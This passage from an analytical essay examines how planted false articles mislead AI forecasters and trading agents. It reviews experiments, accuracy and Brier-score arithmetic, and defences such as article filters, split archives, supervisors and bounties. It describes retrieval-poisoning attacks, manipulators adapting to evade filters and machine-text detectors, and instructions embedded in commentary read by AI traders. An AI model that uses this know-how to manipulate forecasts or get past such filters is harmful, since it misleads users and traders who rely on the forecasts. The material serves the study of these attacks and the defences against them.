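After reading the article, the forecasters ended up on its side 86.0% of the time when its direction proved right and 85.1% of the time when it proved wrong. They apparently couldn't tell which articles pointed the right way, and their accuracy became roughly that of the manipulator's guesses.

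A second test on 37 stocks from ForecastBench gave a similar result. Overall accuracy went from 54.8% to 56.3%. It rose from 58.5% to 87.6% when the article pointed the right way and fell from 51.2% to 26.7% when it pointed the wrong way. These forecasters followed 88% of the correct articles and 73% of the misleading ones, so they may have resisted some of the misleading ones. With so few companies, that difference could easily be due to chance.

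The small overall changes are also uncertain. For the 183 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.2 percentage points to a gain of 11.9. All of these figures come from tests in which the researchers made the forecaster read the article. A system that searched once would usually have missed it, so its average accuracy would have changed less.

### How often the manipulator has to be right

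The false articles added 40.3 points of accuracy when their direction proved right and removed 35.6 points when it proved wrong. If the manipulator is right in a share r of cases, the average change is

change in accuracy = 40.3 × r − 35.6 × (1 − r)

The average change in accuracy is zero when r, the share of questions on which the manipulator is right, is 35.6 / (40.3 + 35.6), or about 47%. If the manipulator is right less often than that, the attack lowers average accuracy. In the experiment the manipulator was right on 96 of 183 questions, or 52%, which is why average accuracy rose slightly.

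Real manipulators may well be right less often, since they usually want a forecast to differ from an honest one. An investor who planted stories to make a bank's 20% chance of failure look like 60%, and did this for many similar banks, would be right about one time in five. If the two effects stayed the same size, average accuracy would fall by about 20 points.

The 47% threshold is low because the stock forecasters had no skill. Suppose instead that a forecaster is right 70% of the time and responds to false articles as the stock forecasters did. In Zhang and Stadie's main test, 82.2% of the forecasts that opposed the article switched to its side, and 90.5% of those that agreed with it did not change.

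- If the article's direction is right, 70% of the forecasts already agree with it and 30% oppose it. Accuracy after the attack is 0.70 × 90.5% + 0.30 × 82.2%, or 88%.
- If the article's direction is wrong, only the forecasts that resist it or move away from it are right. Accuracy is 0.70 × 17.8% + 0.30 × 9.5%, or 15%.

The average stays at 70% only if the manipulator is right 75% of the time. The same calculation gives these thresholds for other levels of skill.

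| Forecaster's accuracy before the attack | How often the manipulator must be right to avoid lowering it |
|---|---|
| 48% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 90% | Even 100% is not enough |

A false article improves the system's forecasts only if the manipulator is a better forecaster than the system, because the article mostly replaces the system's judgment with the manipulator's. In the last row, even a manipulator who is always right slightly reduces accuracy, because the system doesn't always follow the articles.

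These thresholds assume that the forecaster's mistakes are unrelated to the manipulator's, and that a skilled forecaster is as easy to sway as an unskilled one. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, because a forecaster with good evidence might be harder to sway, as seemed to happen on sports questions.

### The prediction-market questions

Zhang and Stadie's 308 questions on sports, politics and economic releases would have been a better test, because forecasters can show skill on them. The paper and its appendices give reversal rates for these questions but no accuracy figures.

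The researchers' method of choosing which side each false article supported suggests that accuracy fell. On most of these questions, the article argued for the side with the lower market price. If a Yes contract cost 25 cents, for example, the article argued for Yes, which would win 25% of the time if the price was accurate. When the price was between 40 and 60 cents, the researchers usually picked the side at random. They also limited the number of markets with extreme prices. Overall, the false articles therefore probably supported the correct side about 30% of the time.

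In the published results, about 67% of the original forecasts opposed the manipulator. After the attack, 74% of those had switched sides and 95% of the forecasts that already agreed had stayed, so about 81% of all forecasts were on the manipulator's side. If we guess that the manipulator was right 30% of the time, regardless of whether a forecast agreed, accuracy fell from about 57% to 38%. The original accuracy was probably higher than 57%, since forecasters are more likely to agree with the market when the answer is fairly obvious.

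This is only a rough estimate, but it casts doubt on Zhang and Stadie's broader conclusion that average accuracy cannot reveal the harm. That conclusion fits their stock questions, where the false articles replaced one set of guesses with another. But if a manipulator attacked a skilled forecaster on many questions, the forecaster's average accuracy would show a drop once enough of those questions had settled.

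### What a push does to the Brier score

Direction accuracy measures only part of the damage. Suppose each event in a long list has a 50% chance of happening, and a forecaster says 51% every time. The forecaster's direction accuracy is 50% and its Brier score is 0.25. A manipulator then moves each forecast up or down by 20 points at random, to 71% or 31%. Direction accuracy is still 50%, but the Brier score rises to 0.29, which is worse, because the forecasts have become much more confident without being better informed.

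A short derivation gives the cost of any such push. Let p be the original probability and y the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The manipulator moves the forecast by an amount δ (delta) in direction d, which is +1 for a push towards Yes and −1 for a push towards No. The new squared error is

(p + dδ − y)² = (p − y)² + δ² − 2δ × d(y − p)

The first term on the right is the original squared error, so the average change in the Brier score is

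change in Brier score = δ² − 2δ × average of d(y − p)

The last average measures how well the pushes point towards the truth. If they are unrelated to the truth, the average is zero and the score worsens by δ², which is why a random 5-point push on Manifold worsens the score only slightly. A push improves the score only if the average is greater than δ/2, so a large push has to point towards the truth much better than a small one.

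The stock experiment shows some sign of this extra harm. Direction accuracy rose slightly, but the average absolute error of the predicted returns grew by 0.27 percentage points. Zhang and Stadie reported these measures instead of Brier scores.

The formula also helps explain Lu and Zhang's main result. They moved the cautious forecaster by an average of 34.6 points, always against its original forecast. A push of that size in random directions would add about 0.12 to the Brier score. The observed increase, 0.188, was larger than that partly because the original forecasts contained some information, so pushing against them usually meant pushing away from the truth. Some of the increase also came from adding articles of any kind, since five balanced articles worsened the same forecaster's score from 0.184 to 0.227.

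### Testing the formula on one-sided pushes

In Lu and Zhang's one-sided tests, d is the same for every question, so the formula needs only the average forecast and the share of questions that resolved Yes.

The standard Qwen forecaster gave an average probability of 49%, but only 15% of the events happened. Its forecasts were therefore 34 points too high on average. False articles favouring Yes raised them by another 21.5 points, and the predicted change in the Brier score is

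0.215² + 2 × 0.215 × 0.34 = 0.19

The actual score worsened by 0.20, from 0.250 to 0.451. False articles favouring No lowered the forecasts by 9.7 points, for a predicted change of

0.097² − 2 × 0.097 × 0.34 = −0.06

The actual score improved from 0.250 to 0.217. The cautious forecaster was 24 points too high on average and Hermes was 33 points too high. The other predictions in the table follow from these errors.

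| Forecaster | Five added articles | Average shift in points | Predicted change in Brier score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Qwen | Favouring Yes | +21.5 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Standard Qwen | Favouring No | −9.7 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Standard Qwen | Balanced | +3.6 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Cautious Qwen | Favouring Yes | +29.0 | +0.22 | +0.25 |
| Cautious Qwen | Favouring No | −7.7 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
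| Cautious Qwen | Balanced | +7.0 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Hermes | Favouring Yes | +15.7 | +0.13 | +0.14 |
| Hermes | Balanced | +2.9 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

The formula predicts the direction of every change and most of its size. For the false articles, it predicts somewhat better accuracy than the forecasts had, probably because it assumes that the articles move every forecast by the same amount. A forecast of 90% can't rise by 21.5 points, and some other forecasts rise by much more. If half of the forecasts moved by 43 points and the rest didn't move, the average shift would still be 21.5 points, but the δ² term would double.

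Real news had caused much of the upward bias that the false No articles reduced. Without any articles, the standard Qwen forecaster gave an average probability of 33% and had a Brier score of 0.159. When it read real news, the average rose to 49% and the score worsened to 0.250. Under the formula, the upward shift alone accounts for 0.083 of the 0.091 increase. The news slightly improved the forecaster's ability to rank events. It gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not in 72% of pairs, up from 71%. The false No articles undid only about a third of the damage from reading the news.

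### Accuracy gained by accident

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, separate three ways a forecaster can improve: reducing bias (a consistent tendency to be too high or too low), reducing noise (variation unrelated to the outcome), and obtaining more information about the outcome. The Brier scores in the table follow from their example, in which forecasters give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads.

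| Forecaster | Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.19 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 36% | 0.20 |
| Sees an unrelated coin toss and thinks it counts | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Sees the first of the two tosses | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |

A false article that pushes the forecast in a random direction has the same effect as the unrelated toss. It moves the forecast up or down by 25 points and adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the score.

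The No articles in Lu and Zhang's experiment resemble a false rumour that the coin favours tails, told to the forecaster who thinks it favours heads. The rumour might bring the forecast down from 36% to the correct 25%, which would improve the score from 0.20 to 0.19. But no such rumour can improve the score to 0.125, because the forecaster still wouldn't know how the first toss came out.

The operator of a biased forecaster can get this improvement without a manipulator. Subtracting 34 percentage points from each standard Qwen forecast, and setting negative results to zero, would have improved the Brier score from 0.250 to about 0.134 or better, while the false articles improved it only to 0.217. The operator would need to estimate the bias from earlier questions, but wouldn't have to risk misleading anyone about a particular event.

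Planted articles can make an individual forecast much worse. In a test where Lu and Zhang found that the average score improved, one question asked whether Denis Villeneuve's next film would be related to *Dune*. The market price was 83%, and the standard forecaster gave a probability of 95%. After it read the articles favouring No, its forecast fell to 15%. The answer turned out to be Yes, so the Brier score for that question worsened from 0.0025 to 0.72.

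Someone who checks only a forecaster's average score can also miss an attack on a single question. The false articles about Tether worsened the score for that question by 0.88, which adds less than 0.002 to an average over 500 questions.

### Why the market's gain is different

In the market that Hanson and Oprea modelled, other traders gather new information because they can profit from the manipulator's losses, but a false article creates no such incentive to investigate.

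*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) studied forecasts from tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. It found that taking a simple average of people's forecasts helped almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and made better use of the information that different people had. The study did not test manipulation, so it supports only the general claim that trading can bring information together.

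A better Brier score doesn't show which kind of improvement produced it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of the same language model with different scoring rules as the reward. Two of the copies reached nearly identical Brier scores, 0.1648 and 0.1653, against 0.186 for the untrained model. They estimated that the first copy improved more by extracting information and the second by reducing noise. A manipulator who accidentally corrected a bias could produce a similar improvement in the score.

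Most questions in that study also resolved No, with only 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolving Yes. News stories often raise the possibility of dramatic events that never happen, so a forecaster that takes each possibility too seriously will tend to give probabilities that are too high. A manipulator who plants stories saying that nothing will change may therefore improve such a forecaster's average score on questions like these.

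This accidental benefit should disappear as AI forecasters improve. All the trained models in Turtel and colleagues' study gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one, and their forecasts matched the actual frequency of events more closely. If the standard Qwen forecaster had no average bias, the 9.7-point push towards No would worsen its Brier score by about 0.01 instead of improving it, and an equal push towards Yes would worsen it by the same amount.

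## Whether other parts of an AI forecasting system can replace counterparties

When traders believe a false story, someone who can disprove it makes money by betting against them. A single AI forecaster has no such counterparty. Developers have other tools, such as averaging several agents' forecasts, adding a supervisor to review them, or filtering out suspicious articles. Whether these tools can replace a counterparty depends on which of the five self-correction conditions they restore.

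### The five conditions without a market

A manipulator has to risk more money to distort a market price further. Planting false evidence takes more time and money if the manipulator publishes more articles, but not if the claims are further from the truth. An invented $2.5 billion fine takes no longer to write than an invented $2.5 million one. Prosecutors might charge a forger, but that risk depends on whether the forger is caught, not on how far the forecast moves.

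In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes getting a tip that manipulating an AI tool's answers could be as easy as posting an article on your own website. He tried it, and ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries repeated his false claim.

An agent that rejects a false story also earns nothing for it, unlike a trader who corrects a wrong market price. The developer wants accurate forecasts, but usually doesn't know which ones are wrong.

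Agents that all search the same archive don't provide independent information. In Zhang and Stadie's rebuilt AIA Forecaster, even the supervisor that reviews the ten agents' forecasts read the false article in 78% of runs on stock questions.

There may also be little time to intervene, because a user can act on a forecast as soon as it appears. Chatbots picked up Germain's claim within about 24 hours, according to an answer from Grok that a reader posted under Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). By the time of that answer, Grok was describing the article as a deliberate fake, but Germain had publicised the hoax himself, which a real manipulator wouldn't do.

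Finally, no money changes hands inside the system when the outcome is known. The outcome eventually shows whether the forecast was good, but the user has already acted. It can also be slow to arrive. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains a forecaster every day on questions due to resolve the next day. Over five days, the system could not retrieve answers on schedule for an average of 36% of the questions.

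### Averaging and supervision

Zhang and Stadie found that the AIA Forecaster was harder to mislead than systems that searched once. When both had to read the false article, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of its opposing stock forecasts, compared with 80% for the single-search systems using the same three models.

Most of this protection came from reading more rather than from averaging the ten agents' forecasts. Each agent read about 22 passages, while a single-search system read five, so the false article made up a smaller part of the agent's evidence. The article changed 60% of decisions by a single-search system, 39% by individual agents, and 34% based on the final forecast, so averaging accounts for only about 5 of the 26 percentage points of protection. With Grok 4.20, the extra reading hardly helped, as the article reversed 96% of opposing forecasts, compared with 97% for a single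 search.

An average also gives every agent the same weight, however good its evidence is. Suppose nine agents believe a false story and answer 80%, while the tenth finds a denial and answers 5%. The average is 72.5%. In a market priced at 80 cents, a trader who found the denial could keep selling until the price reached 5 cents. With Hanson's market maker and b = 100, the trader would need $277 and would have an expected gain of $134 if the true chance is 5%.

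A supervisor could give the tenth agent's evidence more weight. In 29% of the attacked runs, the AIA supervisor's written explanation mentioned that only one wire report supported the event or that other coverage omitted it. But the system replaces the average with the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor reports high confidence, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. A supervisor that doubts the evidence is unlikely to report high confidence, so this rule tends to exclude its forecast.

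But giving the supervisor more power might not help. When the system searched for itself, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those 15 it moved the forecast towards the false article. Its own searches had found the article in all 11, so it had no independent information.

Zhang and Stadie suggest, but haven't tested, a rule that discounts any event reported by only one source. The rule would use doubts that the supervisor already records. But genuine news often starts with a single source too, so the system would respond later to real events. A manipulator could also get around the rule by publishing several articles that appear to confirm each other.

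### Sceptical instructions and trusted publishers

Lu and Zhang's cautious forecaster was told to distrust single-source reports, but it was no harder to mislead than the standard one. It also had a stricter relevance filter, so the instructions may have helped slightly while the filter did harm.

Restricting the forecaster to known publishers worked much better against false articles from obscure websites. When Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, these articles had no measurable effect, and the forecaster's normal accuracy didn't fall. But when the articles carried a trusted publisher's name, 77% of opposing forecasts reversed. A list of trusted publishers therefore needs a reliable way to check where an article came from. Even that check wouldn't have stopped the false Litecoin announcement, because a real press-release service distributed it.

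### Removing suspicious articles

Zhang and Stadie also tested a filter in which the model read each article separately before forecasting and discarded any it judged to be fabricated. The filter removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, not far above the 17% rate in a plain re-run. On their ForecastBench stock questions, misleading articles had lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points, and the filter eliminated that loss.

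It also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine articles among the fresh news that the researchers added as a control. The model can't check events that happened after its training, so real news can look as suspicious as invented news.

Even without an attack, the filter changed 27% of the forecaster's decisions, compared with 18% when the researchers reran the unfiltered system. Only 37% of the forecaster's confident forecasts stayed confident and on the same side. Accuracy on ordinary questions didn't measurably fall, but these forecasters had shown little skill at predicting short-term stock returns, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

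People can also lose a lot by being too suspicious. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, managers who wrongly suspected manipulation gave up 37% of what they could have earned by following the market. The filter discarded a similar share of genuine news, but we don't know how much that news would have improved the forecasts. Lu and Zhang's standard forecaster became less accurate when it read real news, so losing some of it might have helped, though it would probably make a better forecaster less accurate.

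Suppose losing the filtered-out news lowers a forecaster's accuracy by 2 points on ordinary questions, and reading a misleading article lowers it by 25 points. The filter would then be worthwhile only if the forecaster would otherwise read a misleading article on at least 7% of questions. That might be true of a few heavily contested topics, but it seems unlikely for most.

Hanson described on Overcoming Bias how traders who expect manipulation collect more information. The filter has almost the opposite effect, because a forecaster ends up using less information when its developer expects manipulation.

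Manipulators can also adapt to filters. When Zhang and Stadie's simulated manipulator adapted, the filter removed only 35% of the false articles, and 32% of opposing forecasts reversed with or without the filter. The adapted articles were less persuasive than the originals, so the filter still limited what the manipulator could achieve. Lu and Zhang tried a statistical test for machine-written text, which removed every false article but also 5% of the genuine ones. After the manipulator adapted, the test caught only 31% of the false articles.

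### Splitting the archive

Partitioned retrieval is meant to give a forecaster independent evidence. Zhang and Stadie divided the archive into eight parts, made one forecast from each, and took the median. A single false article appears in only one part, so it can affect only one forecast and has little influence on the median.

This cut the reversal rate from 82% to 14%. But that comparison overstates the defence's effect, because the researchers showed the article to all eight runs of the unprotected system and only one run of the protected system. On the ForecastBench stock questions, where the systems searched for themselves, the rate fell from 22% in a single-search system to 14%.

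Splitting the archive made the forecaster respond about a third less to a genuine new article, presumably because a true scoop also reaches only one run. With no attack, the split changed 21% of decisions, while re-running the unprotected system changed 9%.

Lu and Zhang tested a similar method that made a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and took the median. It improved the standard forecaster's normal Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, because these small models tend to give higher probabilities when they read many articles together. One false article reversed only 18% of opposing forecasts, but five reversed 52% because they produced most of the forecasts used to calculate the median.

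Giving each agent different evidence can help for reasons unrelated to manipulation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that agents then herd less and revise their forecasts more substantially. But different articles aren't independent if the same person wrote them. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, a manipulator who adapted to this division of evidence raised the reversal rate from 15% to 38%.

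### Both defences together

The filter may stop an attack that defeats the split archive, and vice versa, so Zhang and Stadie combined them, filtering the articles separately in each of the archive's eight parts. The table shows the share of opposing forecasts that reversed. For comparison, 9% reversed when the researchers re-ran the unprotected system with no false article.

| False articles in the archive | Split archive only | Split archive and filter |
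|---|---|---|
| 1, not adapted | 15% | 11% |
| 4, adapted to the split archive | 38% | 11% |
| 4, adapted to the filter | 17% | 7% |
| 8, adapted to the filter | 18% | 14% |
| 16, adapted to the filter | 26% | 18% |

The combination stopped four articles of either kind, but it became less effective as the number grew. With 16 articles, an average of 38% of the runs still had a false article after filtering. Because the articles were easier to find on some questions than on others, most of the eight runs had one on 38% of questions, even though the average was below half.

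The last row comes from only 42 questions, and the difference between 18% and the 9% baseline could be due to chance. But the increase from four to 16 articles met the standard for failure that the researchers had set beforehand.

The combination also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack and discarded 39% of the genuine passages. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each forecast required 48 language model calls, 40 to judge the articles and eight to make the forecasts.

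The biggest obstacle is that developers can only split an archive they control. The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system search the open web, which their developers can't divide into eight parts. The developers could assign different websites to different agents, but Zhang and Stadie didn't test this.

### Learning from settled questions

A developer can partly restore settlement on the truth by training a forecaster on past outcomes. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a method in which a model makes four forecasts for each event and, once the outcome is known, training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. A forecaster trained this way might learn to be careful with unreliable sources.

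Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (*Do Your Own Research*, 2026) applied a similar idea to both the search for evidence and the forecast. They trained an open model on 2,113 settled Polymarket questions, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model chose what to search for and which pages to read, so the reward could affect both decisions.

Training reduced the model's calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and how often events happened, by 31%. The average number of searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25, mainly because the model stopped repeating searches that had returned little. Searching less could make the model less likely to find a false article, but also less likely to find a denial of it. On questions where the market had been fairly uncertain, the model's Brier score was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

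Afifi and colleagues did not test planted evidence, and ordinary training may teach a model very little about it. If 1% of their training questions had involved a planted story, the model would have seen about 21 examples. Some of those stories would have pointed to the right answer by luck, and training would have rewarded the model for believing them. Developers could add false articles to the training archive so that trusting them lowers the reward more often. This seems promising, but a model might learn to recognise only the kinds of false article it had seen.

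Training also can't help the person who relied on the wrong forecast, because it corrects the forecaster only after the outcome is known. A counterparty can correct a price before then.

### What users already know

People who use an AI forecaster may know enough to reject a strange answer. If the system gives a sound bank a 95% chance of failing, an experienced banker will probably check the evidence and so supply the independent information that the system lacks.

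Experiments on AI advice suggest that less knowledgeable users are easily misled. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer any of them.

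In the first of five experiments, people said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions when they had no AI, and to 6% when they could ask one. In a later experiment, people answered 28% of the questions correctly without AI and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76.

Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised the share of correct answers with AI to 17%, still well below the 33% with the same payments and no AI. People were answering questions about films rather than making forecasts, and most had little knowledge of their own to rely on, though people also tend to consult a forecaster about things they don't know.

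*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had told the assistant to be overconfident. But an overconfident assistant is less dangerous than one that has read a false report, because its facts may still be right.

Skilled forecasters may also resist an AI system's mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) examined 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts moved towards those of AI models, but Spiro found no clear AI influence after accounting for both sets of forecasts moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so AI may still have had some influence.

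### Rival forecasters

A company whose forecasts are wrong may lose customers to a competitor, and a user who compares several forecasters may notice that one disagrees. Competition could therefore reward accuracy and provide some independent information.

The reward is weak, because customers are more likely to judge a forecaster by its average score than by one question. The independence is also doubtful. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 settled questions without letting them search the news, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

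If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by r + (1 − r)/3. The variance falls by 15% when the correlation is 0.77 and by 53% when it is 0.2.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates the problem. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who sensibly gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction. These are also old models, but Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that newer models made similar forecasts too. They used 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament to find the best combination of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Excluding Grok 4 from the pool lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, on a scale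 where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

Aitchison and colleagues explain the value of disagreement with an exact formula:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the forecasts

The spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and it doesn't happen. Their average squared error is 0.13 and the spread is 0.04, so their average forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.13 minus 0.04, or 0.09. If both instead read a false article and answer 70% and 80%, the spread is only 0.0025, and averaging reduces the error only from 0.565 to 0.5625.

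Models that disagree on ordinary questions may not disagree after an attack. Aitchison and colleagues gathered the research before asking the models for forecasts, so the diversity they measured came from how the models interpreted that research, not from differences in their searches. Grok 4 added the most to the models' combined forecast, but a later version, Grok 4.20, was the most likely to follow false articles about stocks in Zhang and Stadie's experiment.

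Users also can't rely on one system to miss an article that another finds. The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system each found the false stock article in about nine runs out of ten, so both would find it about 79% of the time even if those chances were independent. A large disagreement between them would still be a useful warning, since they sometimes respond differently to the same article.

### Paying people to find false stories

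A developer could create the missing reward by paying anyone who proves that an article is false. None of the experiments described here tested this for an AI forecaster, but a simple calculation shows what it might cost.

Suppose it costs $20 to check an article and one article in 200 is false. Someone who checks articles at random will spend $4,000 for each false one they find, so the bounty has to be at least that much. Zhang and Stadie's models, which flagged 98% of false passages and 46% of genuine ones, could narrow the search. At those rates, about one flagged article in 94 would be false, and a bounty of about $1,900 would cover the checking. Having people check the flagged articles, rather than discarding them all, would also avoid losing nearly half of the real news.

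A bounty has problems that a market doesn't. Someone has to decide whether an article is false, often before the event has happened, and the people checking articles have to finish before anyone uses the forecast. A fixed bounty also rewards people for planting a false story and then exposing it. In a market with Hanson's market maker, a trader who pushes the price away from the truth and then pushes it back makes no profit, because the second trade only recovers what the first one lost.

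Developers could instead pay people for improving the forecast, once the outcome is known. Someone who changed it from 80% to 20% would earn money if the event didn't happen and lose money if it did. Hanson's market maker already pays traders this way, so the checkers would in effect be trading in a prediction market. They would have a reason to look for independent information and act on it, but the person who planted the article would still have no money at stake.

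## AI forecasters that trade, and market prices as a check on AI forecasts

AI forecasters that trade could lose money by believing a false story, so putting them in a market might restore the reward for correcting mistakes. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) notes that customers of the brokerage Robinhood can already let AI agents trade stocks for them. A developer can also compare a forecaster's answers with market prices without letting it trade. Either way, the protection depends on someone in the market knowing something the forecaster doesn't.

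### What false news costs an AI trader

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (*Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, 2026) simulated a trading system that combined price forecasts with a language model's ratings of news headlines. With genuine headlines, it earned 19.2% over 14 months of trading ten large US stocks. For each company and each day with news, they then altered only that day's headlines about that company, in ways a human reader couldn't see, and reran the simulation. One kind of edit stopped the model from recognising the company's name, and the other made the news look bad.

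The final return fell by an average of 3.7 percentage points with the first edit and 3.2 with the second. A single day can matter this much because each trade affects how much money the system has for later ones. One edit to headlines about Nvidia raised the return by 4.6 points. The largest drop was 17.7 points, from an edit to headlines about Tesla, but the system still made a small profit, so its owner might not have noticed anything wrong.

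An AI trader can also read a lot of false news without acting on most of it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, tested an agent that made one decision about Bitcoin each day for 60 days. They rewrote genuine news to make it misleading and compared their method with three general-purpose ones.

| Source of false news | False share of the items retrieved | Decisions that changed, out of 60 | Return |
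|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.5% |
| LIFE | 73% | 9 | 39.9% |
| Pliny | 35% | 10 | 52.7% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 44% | 13 | 44.2% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69% | 16 | 22.3% |
| AutoRedTrader, agent also sees price history | 42% | 11 | 32.3% |

AutoRedTrader changed the most decisions, but it also altered the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without that alteration, it changed 14. Price history may have helped the agent resist manipulation, but a difference of five decisions out of 60 could easily be due to chance.

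All three general-purpose methods raised the agent's return, presumably by luck. Profit over 60 days with one asset is very weak evidence of whether someone has misled a trader.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss in one month of simulated trading in about 100 Nasdaq stocks. An agent that chose its own tools earned 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with invented stories. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.8% with the invented stories. Yan and colleagues describe the second agent as more stable, but their comparison doesn't include its return with genuine news. The agent also kept only 27% of its money invested on average, so it may have had less to lose.

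All three studies replayed past prices, which couldn't respond to the agents' trades. They show how much an agent might lose by believing a false story, but not whether other traders would have corrected the price.

### Why many AI traders may act like one

Suppose a contract is worth 10 cents, but ten AI traders read the same planted story and decide it is worth 80. None of them will sell for less than 80 cents, so any correction has to come from other traders.

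If only some traders find the story, the price error is their share of the money times the size of their mistake, as with the whale that Smart and colleagues simulated. If traders find the story as often as Zhang and Stadie's single-search system did, those who believe it hold 17% of the money, and the price rises from 10 to about 22 cents. If they find it as often as the more thorough systems did, that share is about 90% and the price rises to 73 cents. These figures assume that everyone who finds the story believes it.

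Using different models may not protect much against false news. Wang and Saxena took 12 invented reports that had worked well against one model, mixed them into real news, and showed them to four models from three companies. The reports changed 46% to 72% of trading decisions, depending on the model. They argue that human traders used to disagree about the news, so somebody was usually willing to take the other side of a trade, and that AI agents remove much of this disagreement. They didn't test this argument in a market.

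Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly seven models traded across 64 scenarios, after removing the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model. Averaging any number of models couldn't reduce it below about 0.010, which is about what averaging two independent models would achieve.

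More capable models traded more alike, but whether two models came from the same developer made no clear difference. The 21 pairs compared were drawn from only seven models, so the statistical tests probably make the pattern look more certain than it is.

### Simulated markets of AI traders

AI traders can correct a wrong price when they have different information. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) ran 1,772 prediction markets, each with three AI traders and an automated market maker like Hanson's. Each trader received private clues, and the combined clues determined the answer. To imitate manipulation, Galanis started the price at 30, 50 or 70 cents.

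On average, the starting price had no detectable effect on accuracy. In the two easier kinds of puzzle, the typical market's final price implied that the right answer was almost certain. The implied probability was 73% in a harder puzzle and only 50% in the hardest, where the starting price did matter. Nobody planted false clues, and a wrong starting price is easier for a market to overcome than a manipulator who keeps trading.

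Ross and colleagues tested what happens when every AI trader reads the same misleading commentary. Their simulated market had a single asset, noise traders, and AI traders that all used the same model and saw an estimate of the asset's true value. With neutral commentary, the price became more accurate as AI traders replaced noise traders. The researchers then showed the AI traders eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders.

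The experiment shows that a market of AI traders can do worse than random trading, but it left out the people who would normally correct the price, because every trader who cared about the asset's value had read the same commentary. The commentary also included an instruction for the AI traders to use the lower estimate when they traded, which a planted news story wouldn't normally contain.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulation that did include informed counterparties. The researchers first showed three models a fake report that a company was under investigation for accounting irregularities. Two sold every time, and the third sold 77% of the time. They then simulated agents that reacted the same way, along with value traders who knew the shares were worth $100.

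Without AI agents, the fake report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on DeepSeek's model, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs, and with 200 agents, in 92% of runs. With 400 agents, it fell by nearly 10% on average. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the price recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. It recovered quickly partly because these traders knew the true value from the start. After a real hoax, value traders would first have to find out that the report was false.

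The owners of the 400 agents lost 5.2% of their holdings, or about $620,000 in total. Much of that money would go to whoever bought near the bottom, so AI traders that fall for hoaxes could give other people a reason to check the news. Manipulation has a similar benefit in Hanson and Oprea's model, but here the agents' owners bear the loss instead of the manipulator, who could even profit by betting against the shares before planting the story. The simulation fixed the number of value traders, so it couldn't test whether the potential profit would attract more of them.

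AI traders didn't all react the same way to every hoax. The researchers also showed the models a nearly exact copy of a 2013 tweet about explosions at the White House, which had been posted from the Associated Press's hacked account. Two models almost always sold, but GPT-5.6 Luna almost always held its shares, usually to wait for confirmation. In a simulated market of Luna agents, the price didn't move. Differences like this could give a market with several kinds of AI traders some protection against hoaxes.

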